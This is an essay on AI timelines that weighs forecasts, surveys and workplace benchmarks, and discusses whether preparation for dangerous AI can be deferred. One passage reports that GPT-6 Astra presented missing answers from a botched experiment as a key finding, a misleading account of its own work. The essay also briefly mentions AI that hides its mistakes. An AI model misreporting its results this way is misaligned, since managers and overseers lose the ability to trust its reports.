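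On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. His cautious predictions about self-driving cars have proved far more accurate than carmakers' promises at the time. He also expected a "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction.

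This is good evidence against hype about robots, but weaker evidence that dangerous AI is distant. Many of Brooks's predictions about AI concern machines that must move around homes and streets, but an AI could write malware or do AI research without a body.

Brooks has also explained why people overestimate AI. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee, we can safely assume that the person knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and that frisbees aren't food. In 2017 he warned that we make the same assumption about machines, and so mistake good performance on one task for general competence. Today's chatbots can answer basic questions about frisbees, but a system that wins a mathematics contest may still be bad at running a meeting.

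Another reason is that language models learn little from doing a job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that employees are useful largely because they improve over months of practice and correction. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each beginner away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do.

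Yann LeCun thinks AI needs a new method altogether. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems have trained on vastly more driving. In his view, a system that learns mainly by predicting the next word never builds a good model of how the world works. He has also argued that small errors accumulate. If each word has a chance e of taking an answer off course, and the model never gets back on course, then the chance that an answer of n words is still right is

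(1 − e)ⁿ

The formula's main assumption, that models can't notice and correct their own mistakes, is false. With an error rate of 1% per word, the formula gives a 100-word answer a 37% chance of being right and a 1,000-word answer almost no chance. If the assumption were true, Claude could not have helped produce 17 million lines of correct proof, although a computer could point out the errors in that work.

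LeCun's record as a forecaster is mixed. In early 2022 he said that even a future "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He has also changed his estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. In 2023 he spoke of decades, but in October 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", and perhaps much longer. He remains unworried mainly because he thinks engineers can build AI with safe objectives, so his optimism no longer depends on human-level AI being far off.

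Ege Erdil combined several of these reasons in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, written for Epoch AI's newsletter in April 2025. He expected AI to become able to do any remote job around 2045. He argued that people are too impressed by abilities such as mathematics, which are hard for humans but may be relatively easy for machines, and that long, loosely defined projects will be much harder to automate. He also doubted that AI researchers could speed up progress much without more computing power. Erdil still expects AI to transform the economy eventually, so he does not support the view that it doesn't matter.

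### Whether a new method would take decades

Many researchers share LeCun's doubts about current methods. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, 52% still thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

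But a breakthrough need not take decades. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Adding the 52% who thought AGI needs a breakthrough gives 118%, so at least 18% must have believed both that it needs one and that it is at most five years away. The poll is small, but the two beliefs are compatible. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. Training models to reason at length before answering spread through the industry in about a year.

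The new-method argument is therefore a good reason for uncertainty, but it supports a long delay only if there is also evidence that researchers will be slow to find new methods and put them to use. Far more people are looking for them now than in 2017, with far more money, and AI does a growing share of the research.

### What AI researchers have predicted

People sometimes joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The surveys don't fit the joke, because the wait has been getting shorter.

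AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. It asks researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, in which the answer was 2047. In the newest survey, taken in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, it was 2042. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024.

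In the newest survey, researchers put even odds on machines being able to take over every *task* by 2042, but every *occupation* only by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that even the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. At least one of the dates, and possibly both, must be badly wrong as an account of what these researchers believe.

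The sample has problems too. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, since people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work on it.

An older survey makes the recent shift look less dramatic. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that people surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. They asked different people and set an easier standard than recent surveys, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the dates are close to those that researchers give now.

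Researchers who expect AI to arrive late may still worry about it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or more.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would take six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

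Todd mostly predicted faster AI progress than other people did, but several of the predictions were still much too slow. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
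|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
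| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | About 2054 | 2026 |

The forecast in the last row was the furthest off. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered that question in December 2024, and their median forecast was 28 years too late. Todd had given the event only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt did predict rapid progress in mathematics, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

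Todd traces his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains. Test scores tend to grow exponentially at first, so doubling from 2% to 4% is as big a step as doubling from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4%, and then expects a score of 10% to rise only to 12%, will predict far too little progress.

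An older forecast erred in the same direction. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly from comparisons with the brain, and how quickly developers would acquire it. Her central estimate for its arrival was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes her reasoning as impressive but her date as about twenty years too late. Such calculations are very sensitive to growth rates. Suppose human-level AI needed a trillion times more effective compute than existed in 2020. Reaching that level would take about 30 years if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, but about 17 years if it grew fivefold.

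This record is strong evidence against confident predictions that AI progress will be slow. It is weaker evidence about dangerous AI, because most of the forecasts that underestimated progress were about test scores and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now. Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but that the transformation of the world others predicted has not happened yet.

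Marcus, still a sceptic, calls projections of imminent AGI "widely off the mark" in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He is right that some people have predicted AGI too early, but his own dismissal of Schmidt's forecast shows that sceptics have been wrong too.

### How AI does at real work

The best current evidence that dangerous AI is further off comes from testing AI on ordinary work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

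Some of the failures were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A manager could easily miss this mistake because the report would look complete.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six newer models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of ability, also fell short of the standard for an employee.

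Other tests in 2026 also found a large gap:

- **Office projects:** Artificial Analysis gave models tasks that depended on thousands of scattered emails, messages and meeting notes. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, the best model in June, met every requirement on only 3% of them.
- **Freelance jobs:** The Remote Labor Index uses paid projects from freelance websites. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and agents were still below 5% by mid-2026.
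- **Professional assignments:** In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, the overall pass rate is 26.2%, with an average of 2.6% on the hardest assignments.

A low rate of complete success can make AI look further from human ability than it is. As with the 20-step cyberattack, missing one requirement makes the whole project fail, so the success rate could stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly as AI gets slightly better at each requirement. This assumes that the requirements are about equally hard, but the last few could be much harder than the rest. Hong and her colleagues warn that a 65% score may mostly reflect the easier items.

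Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work.

The tests also measure whether AI could replace an employee, but an AI might be dangerous well before it can do that. A model that makes ugly charts may still be very good at breaking into computers. But the failures are relevant to whether AI can take over AI research, since designing experiments and noticing when one has gone wrong are a large part of that job.

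### Why success on checkable tasks may not carry over

AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. A developer can have a model attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times, score every attempt automatically, and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. The same method works for programming when a set of tests can check the program.

Most jobs have no such check. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople about upcoming public projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. This was an impressive start, but whether the plan works depends on customers who may take months to decide, and a developer can't repeat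 that year thousands of times to train the next model.

Open-ended work also requires someone to decide what the problem is. A mathematics problem is stated precisely, but a manager who asks for a clear chart may not be able to say in advance what would make it clear. Public tests of AI favour tasks that are easy to mark, so scores can rise much faster than AI's usefulness at work. Developers may also train models specifically to do well on these tests.

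On the other hand, some of what a model learns from mathematics, such as making a plan, checking its own work and abandoning a bad approach, should help in almost any job. Developers can also train models on open-ended tasks by having people or other models mark the results against a list of criteria, though both make mistakes. Mollick considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that such tasks are only part of most jobs.

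The proofs of 2026 show that AI can do very difficult intellectual work when it gets reliable feedback, but the workplace tests show that it is still unreliable without it. The evidence doesn't settle how much of this ability carries over to work without such feedback. Someone who expects AI to become reliable at that work within a few years and someone who expects it to take twenty can both cite recent results.

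### A reasonable spread of dates

The most prominent early forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which is led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that the group later moved its date for superintelligence to 2034 because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

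In November 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in previous years, largely thanks to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI that could replace every human researcher at an AI company to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

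That evidence is hard to judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's published report, and that OpenAI found only a small speed-up in its own progress on a similar measure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

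LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, is at the late end of the forecasts. In spring 2026 its median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it.

| Forecast | What would have to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
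| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2042 |
| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AI beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Even odds by 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | Even odds by 2098 |

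Researchers and superforecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress, which is a reason to expect advanced AI earlier than the surveys suggest. The workplace tests are a reason not to assume it will arrive by 2027. For AI that can do almost any computer-based job as well as an expert, a reasonable forecast might be a 10 to 25% chance by the end of 2028, an even chance by some point in the 2030s, and a 10 to 20% chance that it arrives after 2060. These figures are a judgement, and a sensible person could put the even-odds date a decade earlier or later.

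Even someone who prefers LEAP's date of 2050 should take an early arrival seriously. A median is only the date by which the chance reaches 50%, and some of that 50% belongs to the next few years. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. For the chance to reach 50% in 24 years, it has to be just under 3% a year, and the chance within t years is

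1 − 0.5^(t/24)

This gives a 13% chance of AGI within five years and 25% within ten. Someone who thinks AGI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, should assign a lower probability to the early years. If each breakthrough is equally likely in any year and the median is still 2050, the chance falls to about 5% within five years and 16% within ten.

AI researchers' answers have the same pattern. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance that they would by 2027. For Ng's comparison to hold, the chance of early arrival would have to be close to zero, as it is for overcrowding on Mars.

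## Whether a distant danger can wait

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who directs a research centre on AI safety at Berkeley, argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that people should prepare for dangerous AI now, even if Ng is right that it is still several decades away. He imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't tell in advance how long it would take to find a way of stopping the asteroid.

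Whether a danger can wait depends on how long it will take to arrive and how long people need to prepare. An asteroid 50 years away is urgent if deflecting it takes 45 years, but not if it takes two. When Ng compares the danger from AI to overpopulation on Mars, he considers only how far away it is. Russell also points out that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

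But the asteroid example makes early work look easier to justify than it is. Astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will arrive, and they know it will still be a rock in 2069. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive or how it will work, and the best arguments for waiting depend on not knowing how it will work.

### Preparation time and arrival time

An invented example shows how much a delay can matter. Suppose preparing for dangerous AI takes 15 years, the median date for its arrival is 40 years away, and there is a 15% chance that it arrives within 15 years. That median is later than most of the forecasts in the previous section.

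Someone who looks only at the median will think there are 25 years to spare. But even if people start today, there is a 15% chance that AI arrives before they are ready. If they start in ten years, they will be ready in 25. To find the chance that this is too late, suppose that the 35 percentage points between year 15 and year 40 are spread evenly, at 1.4 points a year. The chance is then

15% + (10 × 1.4%) = 29%

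Waiting ten years therefore nearly doubles the chance of being unprepared. The table adds some variations.

| Plan | Ready after | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 15 years | 15% |
| Start now, but half of the first decade's work turns out to be useless | 20 years | 22% |
| Start in 10 years | 25 years | 29% |
| Start in 10 years, with better knowledge that cuts the work to 8 years | 18 years | 19% |
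| Start in 25 years, to finish by the median date | 40 years | 50% |

Starting now is still better than waiting even if half of the first decade's work is useless. Waiting looks much more reasonable if people learn enough in the meantime to finish the work in eight years, since waiting then adds only four points to the risk. But people who started early could use the same knowledge to speed up the rest of their work.

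The example treats preparation as worthless until it is complete, but partial preparation might help a great deal. It also assumes that people who decide to wait will stick to their schedule. They could instead start sooner if AI began to look close, which would make waiting much safer, provided they recognised the signs in time and acted on them.

### Whether there would be an alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people will never agree that the time to act has come. He begins with a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Five of the eight groups of three real participants did nothing, even when the smoke made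 them cough.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were mainly afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone know that everyone else has been warned, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects AI to produce many warning signs but nothing that works like an alarm, because people can always say that an impressive result only shows the task was easier than it looked. They had some reason to say this about chess after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its methods were of little use for anything else.

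He also describes a conference panel that mostly agreed AGI was very far off. He asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. One was confident that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense that uses ambiguous pronouns. The best score was then 50 to 60%, and it rose to about 70% within months. The silence suggests that the panel had no detailed model of progress, though someone can have good reasons to think a project will take decades without knowing which parts will be finished first.

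Yudkowsky cites historical cases in which even the inventors failed to foresee their own inventions. He says that Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They achieved it two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he started up the first nuclear reactor.

The Wright story is broadly right. According to *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North Carolina*, a US National Park Service handbook, the brothers were travelling home after disappointing glider trials when Wilbur said that people would not fly within a thousand years. He later reduced this to 50. But by the end of 1901 they had tested more than 200 wing surfaces in a homemade wind tunnel, and by the end of 1902 they knew how to design the wings and control the machine. So even the brothers, who knew more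 than anyone else, had only about a year's warning, and most other people had none.

The Fermi story needs more qualification. It matches the reminiscences of the physicist Leo Szilard, who had been trying to find a way to make a chain reaction. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said 10%, which does leave 90% against. But Fermi had thought of the idea independently and was soon testing it. Within a few months, his experiments and Szilard's had both detected the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. Yudkowsky also recalls, from a source he admits he has lost, that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off.

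Szilard himself is a better example. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, because he couldn't make the reaction work. A few weeks later he heard that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons, and saw at once that a chain reaction might be possible after all.

Two or three cases can't show how often experts are taken by surprise, and Yudkowsky chose cases in which they were. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. He argues that an invention can feel just as distant to an expert when it is two years away as when it is fifty, and the cases support that.

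People can agree on a probability and still disagree about what to do. Rabi told Fermi that a 10% chance of a chain reaction was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

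Since 2017, forecasters have reacted to evidence more than Yudkowsky's argument might suggest. Ord reports in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the average forecast for AGI on the prediction website Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within a five-year period. But anyone who decided at the start of that period to begin preparing in ten years would still have been waiting at the end.

There has been no agreed warning sign, either. Some researchers think AGI already exists and others think it is decades away. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, compares the situation to hikers climbing into a cloud that thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered it. He expects the uncertainty to last until AI is already transforming the world, when it will be too late for anything but hasty, blunt responses.

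### Thirteen years of talks about autonomous weapons

Some preparations need governments to agree, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons show how long this can take. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) explains that countries have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support.

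In December 2021, after eight years of talks, the countries agreed only to keep talking. A Reuters report carried by Adevărul, *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU*, quotes the Swiss ambassador's warning that technology might move faster than the discussions. A UN report had already suggested that autonomous drones might have carried out an attack in Libya. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, voted 166 to 3 to hold its own meetings on the subject. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished another three years of work with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls "significantly watered down".

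On 21 November 2026, in the thirteenth year of UN talks on killer robots, countries agreed to start developing an international text. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". "Diplomats are very slow," Brazil's ambassador said, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The countries have given themselves two more years and have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

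If they finish on time in 2028, the text alone will have taken 14 years, almost as long as all the preparation in the invented example. Countries would still have to ratify any treaty and find ways to check that others were obeying it.

This is only one case. Human Rights Watch says that a few military powers investing in these weapons, most notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, repeatedly blocked negotiations. The delay therefore had little to do with how hard the rules were to write, and starting early doesn't guarantee an agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), which wants a binding treaty, gives a more encouraging example, in which countries used the same convention to ban blinding laser weapons before they were widely used.

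Armies may simply have found those lasers easier to give up. Advanced AI is probably more like autonomous weapons, since the leading countries expect great advantages from it. That makes an early agreement on AI hard to reach, but governments that started later would face the same objections with less time to overcome them.

### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson gives the best-known argument for leaving the problem until later in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expects many competing companies to supply AI that improves gradually, and people to deal with most problems as they appear. For example, if an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the taxi firm would quickly notice and replace it. Hanson adds that people have usually controlled earlier systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and nobody has that knowledge about AI that doesn't exist yet.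 He also argues that money invested now rather than spent on analysis would pay for much more analysis later.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson accepts that there could be exceptions, such as an unusually good opportunity to influence events early. But according to a summary of the same interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he expects concrete signs of trouble before it is too late and doubts that people need to coordinate anything big in advance.

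Hanson's advice partly reflects how far away he thinks AI is. In *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, Bergal (2019) reports that Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century, and suspects that this explains much of his disagreement with people who want to start now. But even with a median of 100 years, there is about a 10% chance that AI arrives within 15 years if it is equally likely to arrive in any year, or somewhat less if it needs several breakthroughs.

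His taxi example is convincing because passengers complain when no taxi comes. It applies less well to an AI that hides its mistakes, or to harm that builds up slowly across a whole economy. The weapons talks are evidence against his view that little needs coordinating in advance.

Ord made a different case for delay in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. AI's later history gives this argument some support, since nobody could test a safety method on a transformer until the design was introduced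 in 2017.

But some research has to happen in stages, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them are hired. If safety research needs 15 years of successive discoveries, the larger budget Hanson wants to save up can't make up for a late start. Ord was less sure of this point than of his others, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

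### Work that can start early

Ord's conclusion in 2014 was that people should do different kinds of work at different times. Money, political influence and people who care about the problem stay useful whichever danger turns out to matter most. He guessed that an hour spent early on recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research on one particular system could lose most of its value if developers switched to another. For AI, the distinction might look like this:

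| Keeps most of its value whatever the design | Depends on details that people may not know yet |
|---|---|
| Training researchers and officials who understand AI | Perfecting a safety method for one type of model |
| Setting up organisations that can test AI | Fixing a list of tests that every future model must pass |
| Making it routine to repair insecure computers quickly | Finding the weaknesses of one future system |
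| Getting governments used to negotiating about AI | Setting exact limits on computing power decades ahead |

The two kinds of work overlap. Researchers learn to test AI by testing existing systems, even if those systems will soon be obsolete. Ord also thought that some early technical research was needed to find out whether the risk was real and to persuade other scientists to take it seriously.

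Rules that come too early can do harm as well as waste effort. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the example of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The restrictions may keep China behind if transformative AI arrives soon. But if it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, and the restrictions may have helped it get ahead. Legislators can reduce this danger by making rules expire unless renewed, but they can't easily undo what another country has built in response.

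Slow projects can still be worthwhile even if AI might arrive early. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving before then. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. Founding a field of research takes even longer. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord that he was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. Dafoe could begin without knowing which kind of AI would be leading in 2026. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and many governments want their help.
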